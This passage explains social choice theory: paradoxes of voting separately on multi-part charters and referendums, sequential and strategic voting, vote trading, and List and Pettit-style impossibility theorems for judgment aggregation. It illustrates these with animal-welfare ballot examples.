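Optimism is less plausible in complicated cases. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, describe a voter whose favourite package contains A, B and C, but who prefers every package without A to every other package with A. She would vote for A only if she were very optimistic or had reason to expect both B and C to pass.

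It is hard to say how common nonseparable preferences are. Of all possible rankings, a third are separable with two components, just under 1 per cent with three, and about one in 780,000 with four. Xia and colleagues cite this tiny share as one reason to doubt that voters' preferences will be separable. But a count of possible rankings is little evidence of which ones people hold. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites earlier research for the opposite view, that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare for families with children. Both views could be right about different ballots. One would expect dependence among components that compete for one budget or that make sense only as a set, and a moral vision is likely to contain both kinds.

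### When separate votes choose everyone's last choice

If all voters have separable preferences and a Condorcet winner exists, separate majority votes will choose it. Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums* that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, separate votes may miss a Condorcet winner or choose a Condorcet loser, a package that loses to every other in a two-way vote. They may even choose a package that every voter ranks last.

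Xia and colleagues give a small example in which separate votes miss the Condorcet winner and choose the Condorcet loser. Five residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool and two want only the court. All four rank the other facility alone second and building both last. The fifth resident wants both, then only the pool, then only the court. If everyone votes on each facility according to their favourite package, the pool and the court each pass by three to two. The town therefore builds both, the worst result for four of its five residents. Building only the pool would have beaten every other package in a head-to-head vote.

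It takes three components to produce a result that everyone ranks last. Suppose our three voters are deciding how to spend the community's money on animals. They could open a sanctuary, hire inspectors, or compensate farmers who give up livestock. The community can afford any two of these, but all three would bankrupt it. Each voter has a different favourite pair.

| | Sanctuary | Inspectors | Compensation |
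|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every measure passes by two to one, yet all three voters rank adopting all three last, below spending nothing. A test for inconsistent judgments would not catch the problem, because the result contains no contradiction if the agenda includes only these three proposals and their negations. The one thing the voters agree on is that the community should not do all three, and they cannot vote on that.

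This could not happen with separable preferences. A voter who ranked yes-yes-yes last would rank no-no-no first, and if all three voters did so, every measure would fail.

The voters' favourite combinations alone do not show that the result is bad. If money had not been a concern, the same three voters might have ranked yes-yes-yes second and been quite happy with it. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots cast in Los Angeles County in 1990, including votes on three environmental bond measures. Separate counting gave yes-no-yes, which fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen and which ranked fifth of the eight possible combinations. About 26 per cent had voted for all three bonds and 25 per cent against all three. But the ballots do not record second choices, so they do not show how many voters were dissatisfied with the result. Lacy and Niou do report an actual case of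 one of their paradoxes, from an internet vote.

### Voting on one component after another

One remedy is to vote on the components in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Lacy and Niou found that this prevents voters from choosing a Condorcet loser or a package that everyone ranks last. Vote-trading, in which people exchange support on different issues, does the same. Both are easier in legislatures than in referendums, and Lacy and Niou conclude that referendums bring more people into democratic decisions but lower the quality of their participation.

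Sequential voting helps because, by the last vote, everyone knows how the other components turned out and is comparing two complete packages. The winning package has beaten at least one other, so it cannot be a Condorcet loser. In the spending example, if the sanctuary and the inspectors have already passed, all three voters will reject compensation.

The order of the votes still matters. If the five residents vote first on the pool, they approve it and then reject the court, so they get only the pool, which is the Condorcet winner. If they vote first on the court, they get only the court, although three of the five prefer only the pool.

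A guarantee that the result wins one comparison is also weak when there are many packages. Xia and colleagues construct a case with three components, two equal blocs of voters and one additional voter. The voters decide optimistically on A, then B, then C, and adopt all three. The resulting package loses a two-way vote to six of the seven others, and every voter prefers any of the four packages without A to this one.

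Xia and colleagues also find that the method works much better if the components can be put in a single order in which each voter's wishes on a component depend only on the components already decided. Voters can then answer each question without guessing, and if there is a Condorcet winner, the majority votes will select it. This condition is far less demanding than separability, but the charter still fails it. If A comes first, voter 3's answer depends on B, and if B comes first, the answers of voters 1 and 3 depend on A.

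### Voters who think ahead

Suppose the community votes on A first and then on B, and all three voters know one another's rankings. Voter 2 can work out that if A passes, voters 1 and 3 will pass B, and the result will be "both". If A fails, nobody will want B alone, and the result will be "neither". So the vote on A is a choice between "both" and "neither". Voter 2 prefers "neither" and votes against A, even though she wants legal standing for animals whatever happens to farming. Voter 3 also votes against A, so it fails.

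The result therefore depends on the order of the votes and the voters' foresight. In the table, voters without foresight optimistically vote for whatever could still lead to their favorite remaining package.

| Procedure | Result | Package a majority prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B at the same time, optimistic voters | A only | both |
| A first, optimistic voters | both | neither |
| B first, optimistic voters | A only | both |
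| A first, voters who think ahead | neither | A only |
| B first, voters who think ahead | both | neither |

Voters can choose a terrible package even when they are well informed and reason perfectly, as Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) proved in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*. They assumed that every voter knows everyone else's ranking and the order of the votes, and reasons backwards from the last vote as voter 2 did. A charter with ten components has 1,024 possible packages. For any electorate of at least 201 voters, there are rankings of these packages for which every voter places the chosen one among their bottom seven and all voters prefer the same 969 others to it.

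The winner has to beat one package at each step, so with ten components it beats at least ten others in two-way votes. It may lose to the remaining packages, of which there are more than a thousand.

Choosing the order more carefully, or at random, does not always help. With ten components and at least 2,048 voters, there are rankings for which every order leads to the same package, one that every voter ranks among their twelve worst. With four or more components and enough voters, there are also rankings that let whoever sets the order get any package they want.

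These theorems show that outcomes this bad are possible, but they rely on rankings carefully built as worst cases, so they don't indicate how often a real community would reach one. They also make the strong assumption that voters know everyone's ranking. Allowing for uncertainty wouldn't rule out these outcomes in general, because a model that allows for it includes full knowledge as a special case.

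Some patterns of preference make strategic voting much safer. If all voters agree on the components' order of importance and vote on them in that order, thinking ahead doesn't change the result. With at least five voters, at least half of them then have the result in the top half of their list. But people with different moral visions often disagree about which components matter most. When preferences are separable, foresight and voting order also don't affect the result, though majority cycles can still occur.

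Another possibility is to repeat the whole vote. *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem in referendum elections* (Bowman, Hodge and Yu, 2014) proposed letting voters revise their ballots after seeing the previous round's results. In laboratory experiments, Grandi and colleagues found that repetition may improve the outcome. It can help people who guessed wrong about the other components.

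If everyone votes for their favourite package, the first round on the charter gives "A only". Voter 3 then sees that A will pass without his vote and switches to yes on B, which produces "both". Voter 2 dislikes this result, but she can no longer stop B, and voting against A would produce "B only", her last choice. No voter can now gain by changing their own ballot, so the community settles on "both", although two of its three members would rather have no charter.

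## Cycles and lost tradeoffs when the components are independent

Drafters could try to choose components that avoid both contradictions and guesswork. Suppose the community votes separately on banning fur farming, hunting and circuses with animals. No ban implies or rules out another, so the results cannot contradict each other. Suppose also that everyone's preferences are separable, so a voter who wants hunting banned wants that regardless of what happens to fur farms and circuses. Even in this easiest case for voting on components, majority preferences among packages can form a cycle, and separate votes can produce a package that every voter likes less than some other package.

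We can write each package as three digits, in the order fur, hunting, circuses, with 1 for a ban and 0 for no ban. The package 110 bans fur farming and hunting but allows circuses.

### What separate votes get right

The best argument for separate votes is that, when preferences are separable, they choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. The statistician Joseph Kadane proved this in *On division of the question* (1972). The separate-vote package is the package made up of the majority's answer on each component.

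If most voters want circuses banned, the package 110 has the minority answer on that component. Changing that answer gives 111. By separability, everyone who wants circuses banned prefers 111 to 110. They are a majority, so 110 loses to 111 and cannot be a Condorcet winner. The same argument eliminates every package except the separate-vote package, because each of the others has a minority answer on some component.

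Kadane also covered the case in which there is no Condorcet winner. If we start from any package and switch its minority answers to majority answers one component at a time, each new package beats the one before it. A chain of majority victories therefore leads from any starting point to the separate-vote package, so that package belongs to the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat every package outside it. Membership can mean little, however, because, as Kadane conceded, the top cycle can contain every possible package.

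### The five-voter cycle

Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) give an example with five voters in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. This version uses the three bans. Each voter cares equally about all three and prefers whichever of two packages matches their ideal on more bans.

| | Fur | Hunting | Circuses | Agreements with 111 | Agreements with 000 |
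|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

Every ban passes three to two, so the community adopts 111. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each opposed two of the three bans and would rather have none than all three, so 000 beats 111 by three to two in a two-way vote.

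By Kadane's theorem, only 111 could have been a Condorcet winner, but it loses to 000, so there isn't one. That loss completes a cycle, since 111 beats 110 because three voters want circuses banned, and likewise 110 beats 100 and 100 beats 000.

This is also a case of Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. A majority of voters disagree with the result on a majority of the components, and they would have been happier if every decision had gone the other way.

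The community need not have chosen 000. Across all voters and components, 111 has nine agreements between a voter and the result, while 000 has six. Separate majority votes always maximise this total, since each component goes to the side with more people on it. But the agreements with 111 are unevenly spread, with voters 4 and 5 having six of the nine and the other three voters having one each. Someone who cares about total agreement can defend 111, someone who cares about how many people are satisfied on balance can defend 000, and both can claim to be following the majority.

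Ostrogorski's paradox is broader because it occurs whenever the separate-vote package loses to another package, even one that isn't its exact opposite. Suppose the community also votes on bans on cockfighting and bear-baiting, and all five voters want both, so the result is now 11111. Voter 1, whose ideal is 10011, agrees with three of the result's five components, as do voters 2 and 3. No voter disagrees with most of the result, so Anscombe's paradox no longer occurs. But each of those three voters agrees with 00011 on four components, so a majority would still rather drop the first three bans.

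According to Grandi, Ostrogorski's paradox began as an attack on representation by political parties. If the original five voters had to choose between a party promising 111 and one promising 000, the 000 party would win, even though a majority disagrees with it on each ban.

### Conditions that rule the paradoxes out

In 1983, the mathematician Carl Wagner found that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over all components, is at least three fourths.

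If the paradox occurs, more than half the voters agree with the result on less than half the components. Even if everyone else agrees with it completely, the average share of components on which a voter agrees with the result must be below three fourths, the midpoint between one half and one. This average equals the average winning share per component, since both count the same agreements, so the average winning share must also be below three fourths.

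The threshold cannot be much lower. With 101 voters and 101 components, 50 voters could agree with the whole result while the other 51 each agree with it on only 50 components. The winning side then averages about 74.5 per cent of the vote, but a majority of voters still lose on most components.

In the five-voter example each winning share is 60 per cent. Adding the two unanimous bans raises the average to 76 per cent, which is enough to exclude Anscombe's paradox but, as the example showed, not Ostrogorski's. Baharav and colleagues proved that both are excluded if every component has a winning share of at least three fourths, provided that all voters attach the same importance to each component. Under this condition, broad agreement on easy questions cannot make up for narrow majorities on hard ones, so only communities that already largely agree on every question meet it.

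Other safeguards depend on how voters disagree. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), by Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, includes the result that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41 per cent of the components (the exact figure is √2 − 1). Voters 1 and 2 fail this test because they differ on two components out of three. A group with both an abolitionist and a contented livestock farmer will probably fail it too.

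A more promising condition, called "single-switch", was introduced by Laffond and Lainé in 2006. It applies if the components can be ordered, with some reworded as their negations if necessary, so that each voter's yes votes form an unbroken run from one end. For example, the components might be bans ordered from mildest to most radical, with every voter accepting all the bans up to some point and rejecting the rest. Even if voters disagree sharply about where to stop, the package chosen by separate votes will beat or tie with every other package. Baharav and colleagues extended this guarantee from equally important components to components with any weights that all voters share, and found a fast way to check whether a set of ballots meets the condition.

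The four different ideals in the five-voter example form one of the smallest patterns that violate the condition. Random opinions almost never satisfy it when there are many voters and components, but a single scale from cautious to radical may describe a community's views on animals fairly well. Such a scale fits a whole moral vision less naturally, because someone can be radical about animals and cautious about everything else.

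Without such a condition, it can be hard to check whether a Condorcet winner exists. Baharav and colleagues proved that this problem is co-NP-hard, so no method is fast on every large case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They see an advantage in this, because opponents of the result will also find it hard to identify a package that would defeat it. That advantage is limited to long ballots, since with ten components a computer can instantly compare the separate-vote package with the 1,023 others.

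### When everyone would prefer another package

The five voters cared equally about every component. People with moral convictions usually care about some components more than others, and a ballot with a yes or no for each ban can't record these differences.

Suppose three voters each want to ban two of the three practices and badly want to keep the third. They give weight 3 to the practice they want to keep and weight 1 to each of the other two. Each voter values a package at the sum of the weights on the components where it matches their ideal.

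| | Ideal | Weights (fur, hunting, circuses) | Value of 111 | Value of 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 110 | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 101 | 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 011 | 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every ban passes two to one, but all three voters would prefer no bans, because each has won two votes they cared about a little and lost the one they cared about most.

The voters' ideals have the same pattern as in the spending example. A shared budget made preferences nonseparable in that example, but here the bans are independent. The result is also slightly less bad, because all three voters rank 111 fifth of the eight packages rather than last.

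Now suppose the same voters give every ban weight 1. They cast the same ballots, but 111 is worth 2 to each of them and 000 only 1, so they all prefer 111, whereas under the first set of weights they all preferred 000. Any method of counting these ballots gives the same result in both cases.

In Kadane's version of the example, each of three proposals takes a dollar from a different voter and gives thirty cents to each of the other two. Each proposal passes two to one, but once all three have passed, every voter has paid a dollar and received sixty cents. Kadane suggested that the committee might do best to adjourn.

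*Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that a rule for the separate votes that uses only the voters' ideal packages can guarantee that no other package is unanimously preferred to the one it selects if and only if it always selects some voter's ideal package.

If the result is some voter's ideal package, that voter prefers nothing else to it. If it is nobody's ideal, every voter has lost on at least one component. Each voter might care about that component more than all the others combined, and then they would all prefer the exact opposite of the result.

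With two components and an odd number of voters, majority voting passes this test because two majorities always share a voter. With three components it can fail because three majorities may have no voter in common, which is also why three majority judgments can contradict each other.

Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, proved the most general result. They wrote about elections to several offices at once, but the theorem applies equally to components with several possible answers. Its conditions are:

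- Voters may have any separable ranking of the packages, without ties.
- The rule decides each component using only the voters' rankings of the answers to that component.
- There are at least three components with at least two possible answers each, or at least two components, one of which has at least three possible answers.

Under these conditions, a dictatorship, in which the same voter decides every component, is the only rule that never selects a package when all voters prefer another. The theorem does not assume that the rule treats voters equally or is the same for every component, so weighted votes, supermajorities and vetoes all fail.

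The proof uses the idea of a pivotal voter. Everyone starts out preferring one answer on a component, and the voters switch to another answer one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one whose switch changes the result. If two components have different pivotal voters, there are rankings for which everyone would prefer a different package than the one chosen. If the same voter is pivotal on every component, either that voter is a dictator or such rankings also exist.

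A community with different thresholds for different components runs into the first of these problems. Suppose a hunting ban needs a simple majority and a circus ban needs two thirds. Sixty per cent of voters want both bans and forty per cent want neither, so only the hunting ban passes. If the sixty per cent care more about circuses and the forty per cent care more about keeping hunting, everyone would have preferred to ban circuses and allow hunting.

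Benoît and Kornhauser admit that the theorem has limited practical force in large electorates. With millions of voters and a few offices, almost every package will be somebody's favourite, so even an absurd rule will rarely select one that everybody likes less than another. This concession applies less to a charter with twenty components, because a town of ten thousand people cannot have a supporter for every possible package. Benoît and Kornhauser are also right that if a method cannot even guarantee to avoid a result that everybody likes less than another, somebody needs to explain why its results should be good in other ways.

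Restricting how voters weigh the components helps. If every voter cares equally about all of them, majority voting maximises total agreement, so no other package can be better for everybody. A majority may still prefer a different package, as in the five-voter cycle.

A shared order of importance helps more. Suppose all voters agree that hunting matters most, then fur, then circuses, and each would give up everything lower on the list to win on something higher. Benoît and Kornhauser showed that separate votes then never produce a package that every voter likes less than some other package. If the components are yes-or-no questions, the chosen package is also a Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to any rival on the most important component where the two differ. But even among people who agree on the order, few would give up everything lower on the list for the top item.

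### Vote trading

The obvious remedy for the three voters with unequal weights is to trade votes. Voter 1 badly wants to keep circuses and voter 2 badly wants to keep hunting, so voter 1 offers to vote against the hunting ban if voter 2 votes against the circus ban. Both bans then fail and only the fur ban passes. This result, 100, is worth 4 to each trader instead of 2.

Voter 3 gets nothing. She wanted to keep fur farming and ban the other two practices, and she has lost on all three.

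The deal is also fragile. Voter 1 wants hunting banned, so if she breaks her promise, the result is 110, her ideal package. If voter 2 breaks his promise too, they are back at 111. The majority preferences form a cycle, with 100 preferred to 111, 110 to 100, and 111 to 110. A unanimous agreement on 000 would be no more stable, since voters 1 and 2 both prefer 100.

If preferences are separable and there are no ties, some majority can gain by trading votes exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If a majority can gain by trading, another package beats the separate-vote package. By Kadane's theorem there is then no Condorcet winner, so majority preference contains a cycle. Conversely, if there is no Condorcet winner, some package beats the separate-vote package, and the majority that prefers it has the votes to pass it. Miller reviewed these links in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and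 Social Choice* (1992).

The majority cycle exists in the voters' rankings before any votes are traded, and trading moves the community from one outcome in the cycle to another. So it is a little misleading to call vote trading a source of instability.

This is relevant to many US states' rules against bundling in ballot measures. Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, has a similar rule, "division of the question", which lets a member demand separate votes on unrelated parts of a motion. Kadane proved that if a committee automatically divides every amendment in this way, the separate-vote package survives every amendment and no other package does.

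The rule achieves stability by preventing votes on some packages as a whole. In Kadane's tax example, all three voters would support an amendment to drop all three proposals, but if the chair divides it into three amendments, each loses two to one. Kadane noted that a member normally has to ask for a division, and that nobody would ask when the whole committee favours the amendment. Voters don't have that choice under a constitution that requires separate votes.

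Bundling can also defeat changes that most people want. Kadane listed nine states that put constitutional revisions to their voters between 1967 and 1969. Five offered the revision as a single package, and voters rejected all five. The other four divided theirs into 37 parts, and voters approved 35 of them. He argued that most voters mildly favoured reform but each change had a few fierce opponents, and that bundling the changes united these opponents against the whole package.

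That is a plausible account, and specialists in state constitutions were already giving the same practical advice. But the comparison covers only nine states, and each chose its own format, perhaps based on what it expected to pass. The comparison also doesn't show which group of states got the better result. If the voters of one state would have approved every part but rejected the whole, they had a majority cycle, and a reformer and a conservative could each point to a vote in their favour.

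### What real ballots show

A "paradox of multiple elections" occurs when the winning combination of answers is the one that the fewest voters chose, or is tied for the fewest. *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998), by Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, contains the best-known real case, from Los Angeles County in November 1990. The ballots with the three environmental bond measures covered 28 statewide propositions in all, and none of the 1.8 million ballots was on the winning side of all 28.

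This is less striking than it sounds, as Brams and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, so more than 99 per cent of the combinations were bound to get no votes. Between 7 and 16 per cent of voters also abstained on each proposition, and a single abstention ruled out a perfect match. The most common ballots were uniform, with 1.75 per cent of voters abstaining on everything and 1.72 per cent voting no on everything. Even the full set of recommendations from the *Los Angeles Times* attracted only 0.29 per cent of voters.

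A result that is nobody's ideal can also please most voters. In one example constructed by Brams and colleagues, eleven voters decide four questions. Eight of them want three yeses and one no, with two of the eight voting no on each question, and the other three want four noes. Every question passes six to five, so the result is four yeses, which nobody voted for, while four noes is the most popular combination. But the eight voters each agree with three quarters of the result, and if they care equally about all four questions, they much prefer it to four noes.

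The paradox therefore establishes only that unanimous regret is possible, not that it occurred in California.

Votes in Congress show the same gap on a smaller scale. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18 per cent of members voted for both, while 36 per cent supported just the trade agreement, 32 per cent just the budget, and 14 per cent opposed both.

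With two components and an odd number of voters, somebody's ideal always wins under majority rule, but a cycle is still possible. If a little over 53 per cent of the members who split their votes had cared more about the bill they opposed, the House would have preferred passing neither bill to passing both. Nobody knows whether they did, though it would not be surprising on bills of that importance.

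Saari and Sieberg's *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (2001) offers a general explanation, tracing these problems to the loss of information that the group had available. The totals for separate questions don't show which votes came from the same person. The paper also develops a geometric method for finding every pattern of individual votes compatible with a given set of totals.

In the five-voter example, each ban passes three to two. The published totals would be the same if three voters wanted every ban and two wanted none. In that community, 111 would be the ideal package of a majority and would beat every other package, but in the original community it loses to 000.

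If three voters pass each of three bans by two to one, there are 27 possible sets of ballots, because any of the three could have opposed each ban. In 21 of them, at least one voter wanted exactly 111. In the other six, each voter opposed a different ban, and everyone might prefer 000 to 111. Publishing whole anonymous ballots instead of totals would show which kind of case the community is in, but not how much anyone cared, because the voters never supplied that information.

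### Voters who weigh the components differently

Baharav and colleagues asked how far a community must depart from the separate-vote package to get one with majority support. In their model, a voter supports a package that matches her ideal on more than half of the total weight and opposes one that matches it on less than half. A package has majority support if at least as many voters support it as oppose it.

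When all voters share the same weights, some package with majority support always agrees with the separate-vote package on more than half the weight. In the five-voter example, three voters oppose 111, but four support 110, which drops one ban. However, a majority prefers 111 to 110 in a two-way vote, so a package with majority support can lose to one that a majority opposes.

The guarantee no longer holds when each voter assigns her own weights to the components. Baharav and colleagues then weight each vote on a component by how much the voter cares about it, so the vote on hunting of someone who puts 60 per cent of her concern there counts twice as much as that of someone who puts 30 per cent. The guarantee they can give in this case depends on *w*, the largest average weight of any component.

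| Largest average weight | Guaranteed agreement with the weighted result |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | at least (1 − *w*)/2 |
| From 1/3 to 1/2 | at least *w* |
| Above 1/2 | at least 1 − *w* |

This guarantee has been proved to be the best possible when *w* is above one half, or is one third, one fifth, one seventh and so on, and it is conjectured to be the best possible for the remaining values. It is nearly worthless when one question far outweighs the others.

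In their example, ten voters want to ban both hunting and circuses and put 66 per cent of their weight on hunting. Eleven voters want to ban circuses but keep hunting, and put about 55 per cent of their weight on hunting. The hunting ban passes by 6.6 to 6 when votes are counted by weight. But the eleven, who are a majority, put more than half their weight on hunting, so they oppose any package that bans it. Every package with majority support must therefore allow hunting, and so differs from the weighted result on issues that carry at least 60 per cent of the weight on average.

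Counting votes equally would have avoided this, since the hunting ban would have failed by eleven to ten. But equal counting also led three voters to adopt 111 when they all preferred 000. In that case, counting by weight defeats each ban by three to two and gives everyone the package they prefer. Neither method works in both cases, and weighted counting also requires voters to report their weights honestly.

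Baharav and colleagues proved that Wagner's condition, an average majority of three fourths, still excludes Anscombe's paradox when voters weight the issues differently, provided the majorities are measured by weight. Large majorities of voters are not enough. Suppose there are a hundred voters and a hundred bans, and each voter opposes a different ban and cares about it more than all the others combined. Every ban would pass by 99 votes to 1, but all hundred voters would prefer no bans to all of them.

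## Which rules that decide one proposition at a time can stay consistent

Majority voting led the community to accept A (animals should have legal standing) and "if A then B" but to reject B (animal farming should end). The community could try to avoid this contradiction by requiring a two-thirds majority, giving some voters more votes than others, or letting a committee block changes. But like majority voting, all of these rules decide each proposition using only the votes on that proposition. If that is what causes the contradiction, new thresholds or weights will not prevent it.

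### List and Pettit's theorem

In the theorem they published in 2002, List and Pettit showed that the trouble extends well beyond majority voting. Number the voters from 1 to n, and let Jᵢ be voter i's judgment set. A rule F turns the list (J₁, …, Jₙ) into a judgment set for the group, F(J₁, …, Jₙ). The theorem concerns four conditions, in which "∈" means "is in":

- Universal domain: F gives a result for every possible list of consistent and complete judgment sets.
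- Collective rationality: F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is always consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: if voters swap judgment sets with one another, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) does not change.
- Systematicity: take any propositions p and q on the agenda and any two lists of judgment sets, (J₁, …, Jₙ) and (J′₁, …, J′ₙ). If, for every voter i, p ∈ Jᵢ exactly when q ∈ J′ᵢ, then p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exactly when q ∈ F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ).

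Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group's decision on a proposition depends only on the voters' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality means that the same pattern of votes must have the same effect on every proposition. Because the agenda includes negations, neutrality also rules out making a proposition harder to accept than its negation.

Suppose an agenda contains two simple propositions p and q, together with "p and q", "p or q" or the material conditional "if p then q". Then, by the theorem, no rule for two or more voters meets all four conditions.

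Universal domain is attractive because nobody knows in advance how people will vote. Real voters are often undecided or inconsistent, but List and Pettit point out that this only strengthens their result, since less rational voters will not fix a rule that fails even when every voter is perfectly rational. Collective rationality gives the community a charter it can act on and defend to its critics. Anonymity means that the result can depend on how many people support a proposition, but not on who they are.

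Independence offers some protection against manipulation. Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that it prevents whoever draws up the agenda from changing the result on one proposition by adding or withdrawing others. List reports a proof that voters can never get the result they want on a proposition by misstating their judgments if and only if the rule satisfies independence and monotonicity, the condition that extra support never turns a proposition's acceptance into rejection. The protection is incomplete, though, because the language chosen to state the propositions can still affect the outcome.

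Neutrality is harder to defend. A community might reasonably demand more support for closing an industry than for letting someone file a lawsuit. Mongin thinks systematicity has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. So someone could accept their theorem and give up neutrality.

With three voters, the proof is short. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether a proposition passes depends only on how many votes it gets. The group must also accept exactly one of each proposition and its negation, so two votes are enough to pass a proposition if and only if one vote is not, and three votes are enough if and only if zero votes are not. That leaves four rules.

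| | 3 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | No votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Minority | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Odd number | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Even number | fail | pass | fail | pass |

In the charter vote, A, "if A then B" and not-B each have two supporters. The majority and even-number rules accept all three, which is a contradiction. The minority and odd-number rules reject all three, so they accept not-A, B and the negation of "if A then B". The negation of this material conditional is equivalent to "A and not-B", which contradicts both not-A and B.

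We can extend the argument to any larger odd number of voters by adding voters in pairs, one who wants A without B and one who wants B without A. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three propositions, so their totals stay equal. With an even number of voters, half can accept A and half reject it. A and not-A then have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

### How one voter ends up deciding everything

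Later researchers dropped both anonymity and neutrality. They kept independence and added unanimity preservation, which says that if all voters submit the same judgment set, the group adopts it. Together, these two conditions imply that the group must accept any proposition every voter accepts. On a sufficiently rich agenda, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the same voter's judgment set always becomes the group's. List's review gives a five-step proof based on his work with Dietrich.

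The proof tracks which groups of voters can get a proposition passed. A group is a winning coalition for p if p passes when everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Under independence, votes on other propositions cannot affect whether a group is a winning coalition for p.

The first step is to show that winning coalitions carry over from one proposition to another. A proposition p conditionally entails q if p implies q with the help of other propositions on the agenda that are compatible with p and also with not-q. For example, A conditionally entails B with the help of "if A then B". Suppose a coalition wins for A, everyone accepts "if A then B", the coalition accepts both A and B, and everyone else rejects both. The conditional passes unanimously and A passes because the coalition wins for it, so collective rationality requires B to pass. Only the coalition accepted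 B, so it wins for B too.

An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. Winning coalitions carry over along these chains, so every proposition on such an agenda has the same winning coalitions. This second step derives from the agenda's logical connections the neutrality that List and Pettit had to assume.

The charter agenda does not allow this step, because a chain leads from A to B but none leads back. The step would work if the community also voted on "if B then A", the claim that if farming should end, then animals should have legal standing. B would then conditionally entail A. There would also be a chain from A to not-A. A leads to B with the help of "if A then B". B leads, with the help of not-A, to the rejection of "if B then A", which in turn implies not-A. This chain is legitimate because each link can use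 different helping propositions. The rest of the proof uses this extended charter, with both conditionals read materially.

In the third step, a winning coalition gains new members. Suppose the votes are as follows.

| | A | If A then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| New members | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone else | no | yes | no |

A passes because exactly the members of the winning coalition accept it. Everyone accepts "if A then B", so that passes too, and B must then pass. B's supporters are the original coalition plus the added voters, so this larger coalition wins on B and therefore on every other proposition, which means that adding voters to a winning coalition never makes it lose.

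This step needs a position like the new members'. The set {A, if A then B, not-B} is inconsistent, but negating two of its propositions, A and not-B, makes it consistent. An agenda is even-number-negatable if it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate some even number of its propositions.

The fourth step shows that the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins. Suppose the voters in both coalitions want both A and B, those only in the first want A without B, and everyone else wants neither. A passes because its supporters are exactly the first coalition. The supporters of "if A then B" include the whole second coalition, so by the third step the conditional passes too. B must therefore pass, and its only supporters are the voters in the overlap.

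The same pattern of votes produced the original contradiction. Under majority rule, voters 1 and 2 are a winning coalition, and so are voters 1 and 3. To stay consistent, the group would have to accept B when only voter 1 does, which majority rule does not allow.

The proof ends with the overlap of all the winning coalitions, which is itself a winning coalition by repeated use of the fourth step. The overlap cannot be empty, because a proposition that nobody accepted would then pass, and so would its negation, which everyone accepted. So at least one voter, say Dana, belongs to every winning coalition. If some coalition that included Dana did not win for a proposition, completeness would make the remaining voters a winning coalition for its negation. That is impossible, because the remaining voters do not include Dana. So a coalition wins exactly when Dana is in it, and the group's judgment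 set is always the same as hers.

### Which agendas escape

Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, proved that, with three or more voters, these conditions leave only dictatorships if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and even-number-negatable. They expressed the second requirement in terms of linear algebra. Three similar theorems follow the same proof but assume more about the rule and less about the agenda. Assuming systematicity gives the second step of the proof, and assuming monotonicity gives the third.

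| Conditions on the rule | Agendas on which they leave only the rules at right | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | non-simple and even-number-negatable | dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Systematicity, monotonicity | non-simple | dictatorships |
| Independence, unanimity preservation | totally blocked and even-number-negatable | dictatorships |
| Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | totally blocked | dictatorships |

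All four theorems also assume universal domain and collective rationality. A non-simple agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, such as {A, if A then B, not-B}. An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one voter's judgments. Its results can be consistent for rankings, since a reversed ranking is still a ranking, but not for the charter. List attributes the two theorems that include monotonicity to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, and the one with systematicity alone to his work with Dietrich.

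If the community votes only on A and B, the agenda is simple and majority voting stays consistent. Adding "A if and only if B" makes the agenda non-simple and totally blocked, but not even-number-negatable. With an odd number of voters, the group can then stay consistent by accepting a proposition exactly when an odd number of people accept it.

This works because every consistent voter accepts an odd number of the three propositions. Someone who wants both A and B accepts all three, and everyone else accepts exactly one. An odd number of voters therefore casts an odd number of yes votes in total, so an odd number of propositions pass, and any such result is consistent.

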